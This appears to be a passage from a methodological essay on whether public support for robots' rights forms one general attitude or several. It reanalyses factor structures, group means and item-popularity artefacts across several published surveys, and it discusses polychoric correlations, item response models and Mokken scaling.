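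*Dublin Anti-Bullying Self-Efficacy Scales* acknowledges that there is no agreed cut-off, but gives two rules that apply to a scale with a proportion of uncontaminated correlations as low as 0.44. The model has an explained common variance of 0.72 and an omega hierarchical of 0.79. It meets the looser rule, which requires values above 0.60 and 0.70 respectively. The stricter rule requires values above 0.70 and 0.80, and the model just misses it on omega hierarchical. *A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Anxiety Scale for Autism–Adults* cites a more demanding standard for a one-factor model, an explained common variance of at least 0.85, which the model clearly fails.

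Small changes in the data or the assumptions can change which of these thresholds the result meets. The eigenvalues from the 200 Americans alone (12.46 and 1.84) give an omega hierarchical of 0.80. A bigger uncertainty comes from assuming that both groups of rights depend equally on the general attitude, which cannot be tested with only two groups of items. If the functional attitude were the general attitude, and the sociopolitical rights depended on it only in part, omega hierarchical would be 0.71. If the sociopolitical attitude were the general one instead, it would be 0.92. Every value in this range meets the looser rule, but only some meet the stricter one.

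A description in *Psychometric comparison of five short forms of the DASS*, a study of questionnaires on emotional distress, fits these numbers better than concluding that there are one or two dimensions. In that description, values somewhat below the usual thresholds indicate a dominant general factor alongside some remaining differences between areas. If the model is roughly right, De Graaf and colleagues' respondents had a strong general leaning for or against robots' rights and weaker leanings about particular kinds of rights.

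### Three groups in the same order

The three groups of respondents in De Graaf and colleagues' regressions are also consistent with a general attitude. The cluster analysis that produced them started with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merged the groups whose answers were most alike. The table shows each group's average on all nine measures.

| Measure | Most favourable (99 people) | In between (245 people) | Least favourable (93 people) |
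|---|---|---|---|
| Support for functional rights | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Support for sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |
| Cognitive reasons are convincing | 5.15 | 3.84 | 1.94 |
| Compassionate reasons are convincing | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Robots will have thoughts | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Robots will have feelings | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Robots will interact well | 6.35 | 5.75 | 5.23 |
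| Robots will be warm and sociable | 4.53 | 3.33 | 2.50 |
| Robots will have uniquely human traits | 4.97 | 4.05 | 3.48 |

The groups come in the same order on both kinds of rights. If the two attitudes were unrelated, one would expect a group to strongly support protection and upkeep but be unusually hostile to political rights, or the reverse. The middle group favours functional rights and leans against sociopolitical ones, but this is not unusual, because the average respondent does the same. The group is within about an eighth of a standard deviation of the overall average on both measures.

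Relative to the midpoint of 4, the group averages suggest a cumulative order. The least favourable group leans against both functional and sociopolitical rights, the middle group accepts only functional rights, and the most favourable group accepts both. Because these are averages, individual members of a group may not follow the order.

Differences between the group averages would produce a correlation of about 0.54 between support for functional rights and support for sociopolitical rights across the whole sample, even if the two were unrelated within every group. The simplified model implies a correlation of about 0.67 between the two scores, which would require only a modest correlation within the groups.

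None of this proves that there is a single attitude, because two separate attitudes that correlate at 0.6 or 0.7 would also tend to produce groups in this order. A cluster analysis divides people where their answers differ most, and when most items correlate, the largest differences are between people who rate nearly everything low and people who rate nearly everything high. The method would divide even a smooth spread of opinion into groups, so the three groups are not evidence of three natural types of people. They reflect the same correlations as the large first eigenvalue, in a form that is easier to picture.

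### Perceived mind as a common cause

A general attitude needs a cause that makes it stronger in some people than in others. The main candidate is perceived mind, the extent to which someone believes that robots think and feel or will one day do so. (Psychologists often treat thinking and feeling as separate parts of perceived mind.) Moral rights usually protect their holders' interests, and a machine without a mind arguably has none. Someone who is sure that robots will never have minds therefore has a reason to refuse every right on the list, from the right to energy to the right to vote, while someone who expects them to have rich mental lives has a reason to take all the rights seriously, even if other considerations, such as public safety, count against some of them.

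The three groups fit this explanation. De Graaf and colleagues did not use beliefs about robots' minds to form the groups, so nothing in the method forced the groups to differ in those beliefs. Yet people more willing to grant rights also expect more thought and feeling from robots, and the difference between every pair of groups was statistically significant on every measure in the table.

A survey that measures beliefs and attitudes at the same time cannot show which causes which. People who like the idea of robots' rights might credit robots with minds to justify it. Experiments can settle the direction of causation by varying the machine's features. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) reports an experiment in which each participant made 13 choices between artificial intelligences with randomly assigned features. An AI that exercised moral judgement to a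 great extent was about 24 percentage points more likely to receive moral consideration than one that exercised none. For autonomy, the difference was about 11 points.

This supports a causal role for mindlike features, but the experiment measured moral consideration, so it can't show that perceived mind raises support for every right together, as a common cause should. A humanlike body also raised the probability by 16 points compared with no body, more than a great deal of autonomy did. Participants may have inferred a mind from the body, or they may have cared more about something that looked like them.

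Perceived mind is also unlikely to be the whole cause. If two scores are related only through a third variable, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with that variable. Perceived mind would have to correlate at about 0.82 with both functional and sociopolitical rights to produce the correlation of 0.67 between them on its own. The published averages and standard deviations suggest a weaker link. Membership of the three groups accounts for about half of the variance in support for functional rights and over 60 per cent for sociopolitical rights, but only about a quarter of the variance in beliefs about robots' thoughts and feelings. Part of this gap is inevitable, because the researchers formed the groups from the ratings of rights and reasons.

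A more direct test would look at correlations within groups of people who hold the same beliefs about robots' minds. If those beliefs explain the general factor, ratings of different rights should correlate much less within these groups than in the whole sample. De Graaf and colleagues collected all the ratings needed and offer their raw data to other researchers, but their 2022 paper does not report this test.

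### Liking for technology and the habit of agreeing

A general factor could also reflect feelings about robots or technology rather than beliefs about what robots are owed. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, a Sentience Institute study, the strongest predictors of moral consideration included positive emotions towards AIs, being a fan of science fiction, techno-animism (the belief that technological objects can have a spirit), and substratism (prejudice against beings because of the material they are made of). Someone who grew up watching films about friendly robots might rate every right a little higher without having thought about any of them, and someone who objects to beings made of silicon might rate every right lower.

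These causes can also work through perceived mind. Mays and Cummings (2023) found that how far participants humanised robots depended more on their own traits than on the robots' features. People who had met robots in real life or felt competent with technology humanised them more. Confidence with technology might therefore make people see more of a mind in robots, which might then make them more willing to grant rights. In that case, liking for technology and perceived mind would be two steps in one causal chain, and a survey that measured only one of them would overstate its independent effect.

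De Graaf and colleagues' three groups give little support to a simple version of the technology explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in how many members worked in computing or engineering, or in how much they knew about robots. However, people can know about robots without liking them, and the survey did not measure liking directly.

Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with almost any statement. Every rights item in both questionnaires is worded in favour of the right, so a habit of agreeing raises all of a person's ratings together and looks like a general attitude. Even a weak habit can have a substantial effect. If it accounted for 10 per cent of the variance in each of De Graaf and colleagues' items and were unrelated to people's real opinions, it would add 0.10 to every correlation. In the simplified model, the share of the total score that reflects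 a genuine general attitude would then fall from 79 to 61 per cent.

A tendency to choose high numbers could also explain why the three groups come in the same order on all nine measures. But that tendency would produce similar gaps on every measure, and the gaps differ considerably. The most and least favourable groups are 2.3 points apart on whether robots will have feelings, 2.0 on thoughts and only 1.1 on interaction. Average ratings of interaction were high in every group, which left less room for a large gap, so the uneven gaps are some evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out.

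The three factors that Mays and colleagues found are stronger evidence. Agreement is also the favourable answer to their items on responsibilities and capabilities, so if only a habit of agreeing connected the ratings, all 30 items would form one factor. Liking for technology should show up most clearly in the capabilities items, which ask whether it is acceptable to build robots that are faster, stronger or quicker-thinking than people. Since the rights items form their own factor, people who support more rights must have something else in common. Agreement or enthusiasm could still inflate the correlations among the rights, and the more strongly the three factors correlate, the larger this effect could be.

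## The view that moral concern for robots has several parts

Mays and colleagues' three factors also fit the view that support for rights is one part of a wider attitude. Other parts include beliefs about whether robots think and feel, whether fairness applies to them, and whether they deserve care, respect or loyalty. If these parts can vary independently, someone might feel sorry for a kicked robot and still find the idea of robots' rights absurd. Researchers have built several questionnaires to measure the parts, and factor analyses of the answers have produced between three and six factors.

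### Support for rights among other moral attitudes

The broadest of these surveys is *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, by Pauketat and Anthis. They recruited 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Participants read that "robots/AI" meant intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, so their answers cover disembodied AI as well as robots.

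The survey had eight measures of moral consideration, made up of 38 items. Two measures asked how far AIs have mental capacities such as having feelings and thinking analytically, one for AIs that existed in 2021 and one for future AIs. Two single-item measures asked whether the feelings of current and future AIs are worth the same as human feelings. On a 12-item scale of moral expansiveness, participants placed beings such as a refugee, a chicken and a robot in an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside. Three items were about fairness, three about willingness to campaign for AIs' rights, and six about support for policies that grant such rights. One of those six policies would forbid cruel punishment or treatment of fully autonomous robots and AIs.

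In their abstract, Pauketat and Anthis report three dimensions of moral consideration: mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. But a model with three factors fitted the answers badly. Its Tucker–Lewis index was 0.68, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.90 and a value close to 1 indicates a good fit. The index was 0.50 for a model with one factor and 0.88 for a model with six. Parallel analysis also supported six factors, so Pauketat and Anthis kept six and then grouped them by meaning.

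| Factor | Main items | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Consideration | Fairness, campaigning, rights policies, worth of future AIs' feelings | Practical consideration |
| Current Emotion | Current AIs' emotions and the worth of their feelings | Mind perception |
| Future Emotion | Future AIs' emotions | Mind perception |
| Cognition Perception | Current and future AIs' thinking | Mind perception |
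| Comfortable Expansion | Concern for neighbours, refugees, chimpanzees, chickens and others | Psychological expansion |
| Novel Expansion | Concern for apple trees, robots and AIs | Psychological expansion |

All six rights policies load between 0.52 and 0.57 on Practical Consideration, and none loads above 0.24 on any other factor. People's support for rights therefore correlates with their views on fairness and willingness to campaign, and is at least partly separate from their beliefs about AIs' minds.

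Psychological expansion is weaker evidence about robots than its place in the list suggests, because 10 of the 12 expansiveness items concern people, animals, plants or coral reefs. Concern for refugees and chickens unsurprisingly forms a separate factor from concern for machines, but this isn't a division within moral concern for robots. The robot and AI items load at only 0.13 and 0.16 on Comfortable Expansion, which suggests that concern for robots is not simply an extension of concern for other beings.

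The layout of the survey may also have helped create the factors. Participants answered each measure's items as a block, and the blocks used different response scales, from four circles of concern to a slider from 0 to 100. People who tend to use the top of a particular slider will give answers that correlate within that block, whatever they think about AIs. Some items are also close to synonyms, such as the three of the six mind items that concern having emotions, having feelings and being emotional.

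### How far apart the parts are

Separate factors can still be closely related, and some of the eight measures correlate strongly. Support for rights policies correlates at 0.81 with believing that fairness applies to AIs, 0.77 with willingness to campaign and 0.60 with perceiving minds in future AIs, but only 0.30 with moral expansiveness.

These figures slightly understate the links because every answer contains some random error. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas roughly corrects for this. After correction, support for rights correlates at about 0.90 with fairness, 0.69 with future minds and 0.36 with moral expansiveness. Attitudes to rights and to fairness are almost identical in this sample, while beliefs about minds are related but distinct.

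The same correlations allow a partial test of whether perceived mind causes a general attitude to rights. When beliefs about future minds are held constant, support for rights still has a partial correlation of 0.67 with willingness to campaign and 0.71 with fairness. Something other than perceived mind must connect these attitudes, although the test compares support for rights with related attitudes rather than comparing different kinds of rights.

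Part of that connection may have little to do with AIs. Pauketat and Anthis also wrote three items about campaigning against harmful behaviour by AIs, including one about signing a petition to protect people from harmful robots. They expected supporters of AIs' rights to reject these items. Instead, people who were more willing to campaign for AIs also tended to be more willing to campaign against their harmful behaviour, so the researchers dropped the three items. They suggest that the mixture of items confused participants. A habit of agreeing with survey items or a general willingness to sign petitions would produce the same pattern.

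The parts also have different predictors, which is further evidence that they are distinct. Pauketat and Anthis ran their regressions on nearly the whole sample, which avoids the problem De Graaf and colleagues created by sorting people into groups first. The table shows standardised coefficients for three of the measures. The sign is reversed for fairness because the original measure gives people higher scores for excluding AIs from fairness.

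| Predictor | Minds in future AIs | Moral expansiveness | Fairness applies to AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a science fiction fan | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Techno-animism | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Substratism | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Thinking in abstract terms | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Variance explained by all predictors | 44% | 17% | 70% |

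Moral expansiveness differs from the other two columns, as one would expect of a scale that is mostly about beings other than AIs. Those two columns have the same predictors in similar proportions, as a shared attitude to AIs would produce. The coefficients for substratism need some caution, however, because one item on that scale is that artificial beings always count for less than humans morally, which is itself close to a denial of moral consideration.

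A cluster analysis also supports a broad shared attitude. It sorted participants into groups of 63, 110 and 110 with high, middling and low moral consideration, much like the three groups in De Graaf and colleagues' survey. Choosing three groups was partly a judgement, since one statistical criterion indicated two and another indicated eight. Pauketat and Anthis describe the result as a gradient rather than clearly separate types of people.

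### Six kinds of moral patiency

In *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, Banks and Bowman (2023) based a scale on moral foundations theory instead of combining existing measures. The theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, holds that moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, namely care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Banks and Bowman define perceived moral patiency as "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration", and their scale, developed in three studies, has one factor for each concern.

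The final scale has 18 items, three for each factor, which the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* page lists in full:

| Factor | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Care | This robot should have its opinions considered |
| Fairness | This robot should have advocates for equal rights |
| Authority | This robot should be respected |
| Loyalty | This robot should have a devoted protector |
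| Purity | This robot should be protected from violent or lewd media |
| Liberty | This robot should be freed from control by others |

Banks and Bowman report that the six factors hold both when people judge robots in principle and when they judge a robot in a particular context. This makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of one set of answers. The HRI Scale Database reviewers rated the scale 92 per cent. It failed only the requirement to publish how strongly every item in the initial set was tied to the factors.

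A six-factor structure can replicate and still add little to a single score. Three items with nearly the same meaning will almost inevitably form a factor, and the three liberty items are that the robot should be "programmed to be free", "freed from control by others" and "given free reign". The six factors add less the more closely they correlate.

Suppose, for illustration, that items on the same factor correlate at 0.7 and items on different factors at 0.6. The factors would then correlate at 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 0.86. In a confirmatory analysis with a few hundred respondents, six factors would fit clearly better than one, because even small differences between correlations are detectable in a sample of that size. Yet omega hierarchical would be 0.95, and the six narrower attitudes together would account for less than 3 per cent of the variance in total scores. A researcher could therefore correctly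 report six factors and still add up all 18 ratings with very little loss of information.

The items also vary in how clearly they concern moral patients. One authority item is about admiring a robot for its skills, which people can do without believing that anyone could wrong it, just as they admire a racing car. Another item would allow the robot only "wholesome information", which is hard to reconcile with the item about giving it free rein. If ratings of those two items correlated positively, general goodwill or a habit of agreeing would explain this better than a consistent view of what robots are owed.

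More importantly for the question of rights, none of the 18 items in the final scale concerns attacking, damaging or destroying a robot, so the scale can't show whether people separate physical integrity from equality or freedom. Banks had earlier collected 1,395 stories by 465 people about how humans might treat social robots morally or immorally, according to *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (Banks, 2025). *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, the 2021 paper that first analysed the stories, sorted them into themes under each moral foundation. Yet physical attack appeared 131 times in those stories, more often than any other theme under care and harm.

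One theme in the stories, which Banks called "guard", resembles De Graaf and colleagues' functional factor. It combines protecting the robot's body with keeping it working. The theme comes from a researcher's reading of the stories, not a statistical analysis, but it shows that someone who doesn't start from a list of rights can see protection and upkeep as one kind of concern.

### The Moral Concern for Robots Scale

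Protection is more central to the Moral Concern for Robots Scale. Nomura, Kanda and Yamada (2019), in *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*, set out to measure whether people believe that a robot has moral standing and deserves protection and moral care. In an online survey of 200 people, scores on the scale predicted how willing people were to help or otherwise benefit a robot.

This first version was poorly documented, meeting only five of the 13 points on the checklist in the HRI Scale Database's entry *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024). The paper did not, for example, define moral concern or test the factor structure a second time. It also did not list the final items, so readers cannot tell from it whether any item concerned a right.

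The 2025 version of the scale is much better supported. An exploratory analysis of 500 people's answers produced three factors, and a confirmatory analysis of another 500 people's answers supported them. De Graaf and colleagues' two factors have never been tested this way. The 2025 results are good evidence that moral concern for robots is not a single undifferentiated feeling. But the three factors, like Banks and Bowman's six, could be stable and still correlate very closely.

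A single score can hide such divisions. An earlier experiment, *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), treated its 30-item measure of moral concern as one scale because the measure's alpha was 0.87. With 30 items, that alpha implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.18, compared with 0.53 in the simplified model of De Graaf and colleagues' data. Items so weakly correlated could easily reflect several factors. The total score correlated at about 0.41 with mind perception, so moral concern and perceived mind again appear related but distinct.

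### A questionnaire whose moral factor did not hold up

The Attitudes towards Social Robots (ASOR) scale shows that other researchers may not find a division reported in an earlier study. Its developers wrote 37 items to cover five ways of relating to a robot, one of which was treating it as a moral agent or patient. A factor analysis of 339 people's answers produced three factors instead of five, and the developers kept 25 items. They named the factors mental capacities, socio-practical capacities (such as giving trustworthy advice) and socio-moral status.

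In *Attitudes towards Social Robots (ASOR)*, Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024) gave the 25 items to 202 people, who each watched a short video of one of four robots, ranging from a wheeled delivery robot to a humanoid called Telenoid. Internal consistency (alpha) was 0.88 for mental capacities and 0.80 for socio-practical capacities, but only 0.56 for socio-moral status. In a new exploratory analysis, only the mental capacities factor roughly matched what was expected.

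The new analysis probably kept too many factors. It kept six because six eigenvalues were above 1, but the last two, 1.09 and 1.04, were smaller than the fifth and sixth eigenvalues that random answers from 200 people to 25 items would give. Keeping too many factors can separate items that belong together, which may be why so few of the socio-practical items stayed on one factor. But it can't explain the low alpha for socio-moral status, because alpha doesn't depend on the number of factors.

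The wording of the items offers a better explanation. The socio-moral status items include whether the respondent would store the robot in a broom cupboard, feel embarrassed to be seen hugging it, or be afraid of it. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues observe that the three items that still grouped together seem to measure discomfort around robots. Discomfort is a poor measure of moral status, since people can be uneasy around a being they would never harm.

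Two other items come much closer to moral concern: whether it matters how people treat the robot, and whether the respondent would feel sorry for it if others kicked it or spoke badly to it. The developers had placed both under mental capacities, but in the new data the two items formed their own factor, with loadings of 0.71 and 0.78. Two items are too few for a dependable factor, and Dobrosovestnova and colleagues interpreted only factors with at least four. The result is still a hint that sympathy for a mistreated robot is separate from believing that it has a mind.

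### Whether divided concern means divided attitudes to rights

Even if moral concern for robots has three or six parts, attitudes to rights could all belong to one of them. Factor analysis can only divide the items in a questionnaire, and these questionnaires combine rights with beliefs about minds, feelings towards robots and ideas about how to treat them. Similarly, a school test that mixes arithmetic with spelling will yield two factors, but that result doesn't show whether addition and division draw on different abilities.

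ASOR has no items on rights, so its three factors do not bear directly on the question. The Perceived Moral Patiency scale has one item that mentions equal rights, on the fairness factor, and three on freedom, on the liberty factor. This is the only sign in these questionnaires that claims resembling rights might divide into separate dimensions. It is a weak sign because the two factors could correlate very highly, Banks and Bowman wrote separate sets of items for fairness and liberty from the start, and Mays and colleagues found items on citizenship and on a robot's control over itself on the same factor.

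Pauketat and Anthis provide the most relevant evidence, which suggests that these attitudes form a single dimension. Their six policy items come from a study by Lima and colleagues, which covered policies as different as protection from cruelty and a right to hold assets. The item on cruelty loads on the same factor as the other five, and about as strongly. If people separated protection from all other rights as sharply as they separate AIs' emotions from AIs' thinking, that item should have loaded differently.

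However, six items are too few to reveal a moderate division. Suppose three concerned protection and three political rights, with the same correlations as in the simplified model of De Graaf and colleagues' data (0.60 within each group and 0.44 between the groups). Their second eigenvalue would be 1 + 2 × 0.60 − 3 × 0.44, or 0.88, while random answers from 283 people would give about 1.1. Parallel analysis would therefore have kept one factor for rights even if the division De Graaf and colleagues reported were real. The 32 other items make the division still harder to detect, because the largest differences in the data are between rights and other subjects.

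A survey could test both views by asking about a long list of rights and separately measuring perceived mind, fairness and sympathy for mistreated robots. If support for protection from abuse correlated more strongly with sympathy than with support for the right to vote, the division in moral concern would extend to rights. If support for each right instead correlated more strongly with support for the other rights than with any of the other measures, support for rights could be a single part of moral concern among many.

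## Whether popular and unpopular rights only look like separate factors

De Graaf and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of people accept most of the functional rights in their survey, such as those concerning protection and upkeep, whereas the sociopolitical rights are much less popular. Items of similar popularity can form a factor even when one attitude lies behind all the answers. If that happened here, the survey would lose its main evidence for two attitudes.

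An item's popularity is how readily respondents in general accept it. Psychometricians call this item difficulty, because they often study ability tests, where few people get a difficult question right.

### How one attitude can produce two factors

Suppose a survey asks yes-or-no questions about six rights, three popular and three unpopular. 80 per cent of people accept all three popular rights, and 20 per cent accept all three unpopular ones. Everyone who accepts an unpopular right also accepts all the popular ones. So 20 per cent of people reject all six rights, 60 per cent accept only the popular three, and 20 per cent accept all six. These answers form a perfect cumulative order, and a single attitude, ranging from unwilling to very willing to grant robots rights, accounts for all of them.

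Within each group of three, the same people say yes to every item, so the correlations are 1. Between a popular and an unpopular right, the correlation is the share of people who accept both, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the product of the standard deviations:

(0.20 − 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.25

Two yes-or-no items with these popularities cannot correlate more strongly than 0.25. A correlation of 1 would require the same people to say yes to both, but four times as many people accept one as the other. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.75, and the second is 1 + 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 2.25. Parallel analysis would keep both factors, and an analyst might name them "basic rights" and "advanced rights" without noticing that they only separate popular rights from unpopular ones.

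Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* describes a 1941 analysis by Guilford of a test in which people judged which of two tones was higher. Its ten parts differed only in how far apart the tones were, yet Guilford found three factors, which roughly followed the difficulty of the parts. He could not explain them but accepted them as distinct abilities.

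The same thing can happen with political attitudes and behaviour. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Van Schuur, 2003) uses invented answers from 100 people to six questions on political participation. Between 45 and 50 of them vote in each of three kinds of election, but only ten go to party meetings, five campaign and two run for office. The answers follow a perfect cumulative order, but the first two eigenvalues are 3.36 and 1.71, and voting and party activity fall on separate components.

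A real survey on abortion is closer to the case of robots' rights, because its popular and unpopular items also differ in content. *Using Mokken scale analysis to develop unidimensional scales* (Gillespie, TenVergert and Kingma, 1987) analysed the answers of 10,897 Americans on when abortion should be legal. Between 83 and 90 per cent supported legal abortion after rape, for a serious defect in the baby or for a danger to the woman's health. About half supported it for a family too poor for another child, an unmarried woman who doesn't want to marry the father, or a married woman who wants no more children. An ordinary analysis gave two factors, which other researchers had interpreted as attitudes to medical and social reasons.

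Gillespie and colleagues argue that the second factor comes from the difference in popularity. Their published percentages support a cumulative order, in which people who accept the less popular reason for abortion also accept the more popular one. 47 per cent accepted abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, and nearly all of them, 46 per cent of the sample, also accepted it for a serious defect. But Muthén had still found two factors using a method that allowed for yes-or-no answers. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that his method corrected only part of the distortion. The disagreement shows how hard it is to separate popularity from content when the two coincide.

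### What changes with seven-point ratings

De Graaf and colleagues' respondents chose among seven ratings, which preserve much more information than a yes or no. Suppose seven people have general attitudes to robots' rights from 1 to 7. Each person rates a popular right two points above their general attitude and an unpopular right two points below it, within the limits of 1 and 7. In the second pair of rows, the shift is three points each way.

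| Right | Ratings by the seven people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Popular (two points up) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 5.57 |
| Unpopular (two points down) | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.43 |
| Popular (three points up) | 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6.14 |
| Unpopular (three points down) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.86 |

With the two-point shift, ratings of the popular and unpopular rights correlate at 0.85. Recoding ratings of 5 and above as yes and the rest as no would lower the correlation to 0.26. For six items, three of each kind, it would also raise the second eigenvalue from 0.46 to 2.23.

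The correlation is still below 1 because of floor and ceiling effects, in which people with different attitudes give the same rating once they reach an end of the scale. The three most willing people all give the popular right a 7, but their ratings of the unpopular one differ. The three-point shift pushes more people to the ends, so the correlation drops to 0.58 and the second eigenvalue rises to 1.26. More response options therefore help only if people use them. When Van Schuur gave his own example four response options, the second eigenvalue fell only from 1.71 to 1.39.

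Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, simulated 2,400 surveys of 2,000 respondents each, in which every five-point rating came from a single attitude plus random error. Parallel analysis often found too many factors, particularly with more than eight items. This happened more often when the items differed more in popularity, and somewhat less often when the answers contained more random error. Formal tests of fit did worse, rejecting the correct one-factor model in the great majority of cases. So even if a confirmatory analysis of attitudes to robots' rights favoured two factors, the split could still be an artefact.

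### Is the gap in support large enough?

One standard check is to compare the average ratings of the items on each factor. In *Cautions Regarding Item-Level Factor Analyses*, O'Connor quotes the statistician Bernstein's advice that a large difference is a strong reason to attribute the factors to statistics instead of content. The average ratings for de Graaf and colleagues' factors differ by 1.55 points, so popularity could plausibly explain why the factors look separate. They also used O'Connor's own method of parallel analysis, which he warns can mislead when researchers apply it to ordinary correlations between ratings.

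De Graaf and colleagues used alpha factoring, which is less sensitive to non-normal ratings, but this is only a weak defence because the method starts from correlations between items that floor and ceiling effects have already lowered. The different predictors of the two attitudes would be better evidence that they are separate, since popularity alone doesn't obviously explain the difference. But those regressions have the problems described earlier, and floor effects add another, because no belief can predict much about attitudes to political rights where nearly everyone rejects them.

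The size of the gap is more informative, because it allows a rough estimate of how much distortion the gap would cause. The estimate assumes that opinions on each right follow a bell curve and that people whose opinion lies beyond an end of the scale choose the end rating. It also assumes that a single attitude produces all the answers and that items within each group correlate at 0.60, as in the simplified model used earlier. With the published averages and realistic standard deviations, popular and unpopular items would still correlate at about 0.58, whereas the correlation had to be 0.44 in the simplified model to reproduce the published eigenvalues. The second eigenvalue would be about 0.6, far below the published 1.75.

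The gap would have to be much wider to come close. If every functional right averaged 5.7 and every sociopolitical right 2.3, more than twice the published gap, the correlation between the groups would be about 0.48 and the second eigenvalue about 1.4. On this estimate, popularity probably strengthens the second factor a little but does not create it.

This is consistent with van der Eijk and Rose's warnings, because some of their items were much more extreme. Before any random error, about three quarters of a bell-shaped population would give the most popular item the top rating, and about 70 per cent would give one of the least popular the lowest. Some of De Graaf and colleagues' rights might be just as extreme. Their paper gives averages only for the two groups of rights, so voting could be far less popular than the sociopolitical average suggests. If many people rated voting 1 and many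 rated updates 7, the correlation between those two items would be understated by much more than the calculation implies.

Knowing the average and the full distribution of ratings for each right would resolve much of this. If popularity created the factors, the loadings should follow the averages closely, and the most popular sociopolitical rights should load almost as much on the functional factor as on the sociopolitical one. The best comparisons are between equally popular rights that differ in content. For instance, if a fair trial and freedom of expression had similar averages, popularity could not explain why they fell on different factors.

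### Polychoric correlations and item response models

Polychoric correlations are the usual remedy. They treat each rating as a rough report of an unobserved opinion that can take any value. They assume that this opinion follows a bell curve, which thresholds divide into the seven response options. The analyst estimates the thresholds for each item, then finds the correlation between the opinions behind two items that best accounts for how often each combination of ratings occurs. Popular items have lower thresholds. For yes-or-no items, the result is called a tetrachoric correlation.

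In the six-item example, every answer depends on the same opinion, so all the tetrachoric correlations are 1. The first eigenvalue becomes 6 and the false second factor disappears. The correction can also matter with real data. *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables* analysed 150 people's answers to a 35-question reasoning test that probably measures one ability. One method suggested three factors when it used ordinary correlations, but only one factor when it used polychoric correlations.

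The correction would probably be small for De Graaf and colleagues' data. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, it would raise the correlation between the two factors from 0.72 to about 0.75 and lower the second eigenvalue from 1.75 to about 1.65. An analysis of the real ratings could give a different answer, but it would also assume a bell curve, which is doubtful if a sizeable minority rejects every right for robots on principle. Van der Eijk and Rose also found that polychoric correlations reduced the risk of false factors but did not remove it, and these correlations can be inaccurate in small samples or for very lopsided items.

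Item response models describe each answer directly, without first reducing the data to correlations. For a yes-or-no item, a common model is:

probability of yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the person's attitude, *d* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates people with different attitudes. Suppose *a* is 1, a popular right has a difficulty of −2 and an unpopular right has a difficulty of 2. Someone with an attitude of 0 has an 88 per cent chance of accepting the popular right and a 12 per cent chance of accepting the unpopular one. For someone with an attitude of 2, the chances are 98 and 50 per cent. The same difference in attitude raises support for the popular right by 10 percentage points and for the unpopular one by 38. Ordinary factor analysis can't represent this because it uses straight-line relations.

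The Rasch model, the simplest version, gives every item the same *a*. Gillespie and colleagues cite simulations in which measures of fit based on it failed to distinguish one dimension from several, so a model that lets *a* vary would be safer here. Seven-point ratings also require six thresholds per item, so a model of De Graaf and colleagues' 20 rights would have 120 thresholds and 20 values of *a*. Their 439 respondents might be too few to estimate all of these precisely.

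The useful test is to compare a model with one attitude to a model with two, letting the rights differ in popularity in both. If the second attitude hardly improved predictions for new respondents, popularity would be the better explanation. If it clearly improved them and the rights still divided by content, the division would be much harder to dismiss as an effect of popularity.

### Mokken scaling and the order of rights

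Mokken scaling tests for a cumulative order while allowing for some inconsistent answers. It assumes that people with stronger attitudes are at least as likely to accept each item, but not that the probability of acceptance follows a particular curve. An error occurs when someone accepts a less popular item but rejects a more popular one, such as granting robots votes but refusing them energy.

Counting errors is not enough, because they are rare whenever one item is much more popular than the other. If 80 per cent of people accept energy, 20 per cent accept votes, and the two attitudes are completely unrelated, only 4 per cent will accept votes and reject energy. Mokken scaling therefore uses a coefficient called *H*:

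*H* = 1 − (observed errors ÷ errors expected by chance)

In Van Schuur's example, 60 of 100 people accept one item and 20 accept another. Chance would produce eight errors, so if there are only two, *H* is 0.75. Unrelated items have an *H* of 0, and a perfect cumulative order has an *H* of 1. By convention, a scale is weak from 0.3, medium from 0.4 and strong from 0.5. For seven-point ratings, an extension of the method divides each item into six steps, such as whether a person gave at least a 2 or at least a 3, and weighs the errors among these steps.

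The six abortion items have an *H* of 0.81, the main reason Gillespie and colleagues treat them as one scale. However, several closely related attitudes can also produce a high *H*. *Construction of a questionnaire based on the Health Action Process Approach* reports an *H* of 0.45 for 27 items measuring several influences on whether parents brush their children's teeth. Together the items qualified as a medium scale, although most of the separate subscales were stronger.

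De Graaf and colleagues' rights would very probably pass as well. *H* is the covariance between items divided by the highest covariance their popularities allow, so for items with similar variances it can't be much lower than the average correlation. The simplified model contains two factors, yet its average correlation is about 0.53, which is enough for a strong scale. Someone who believes in one general attitude could cite a strong scale as evidence, but it wouldn't refute the two-factor view.

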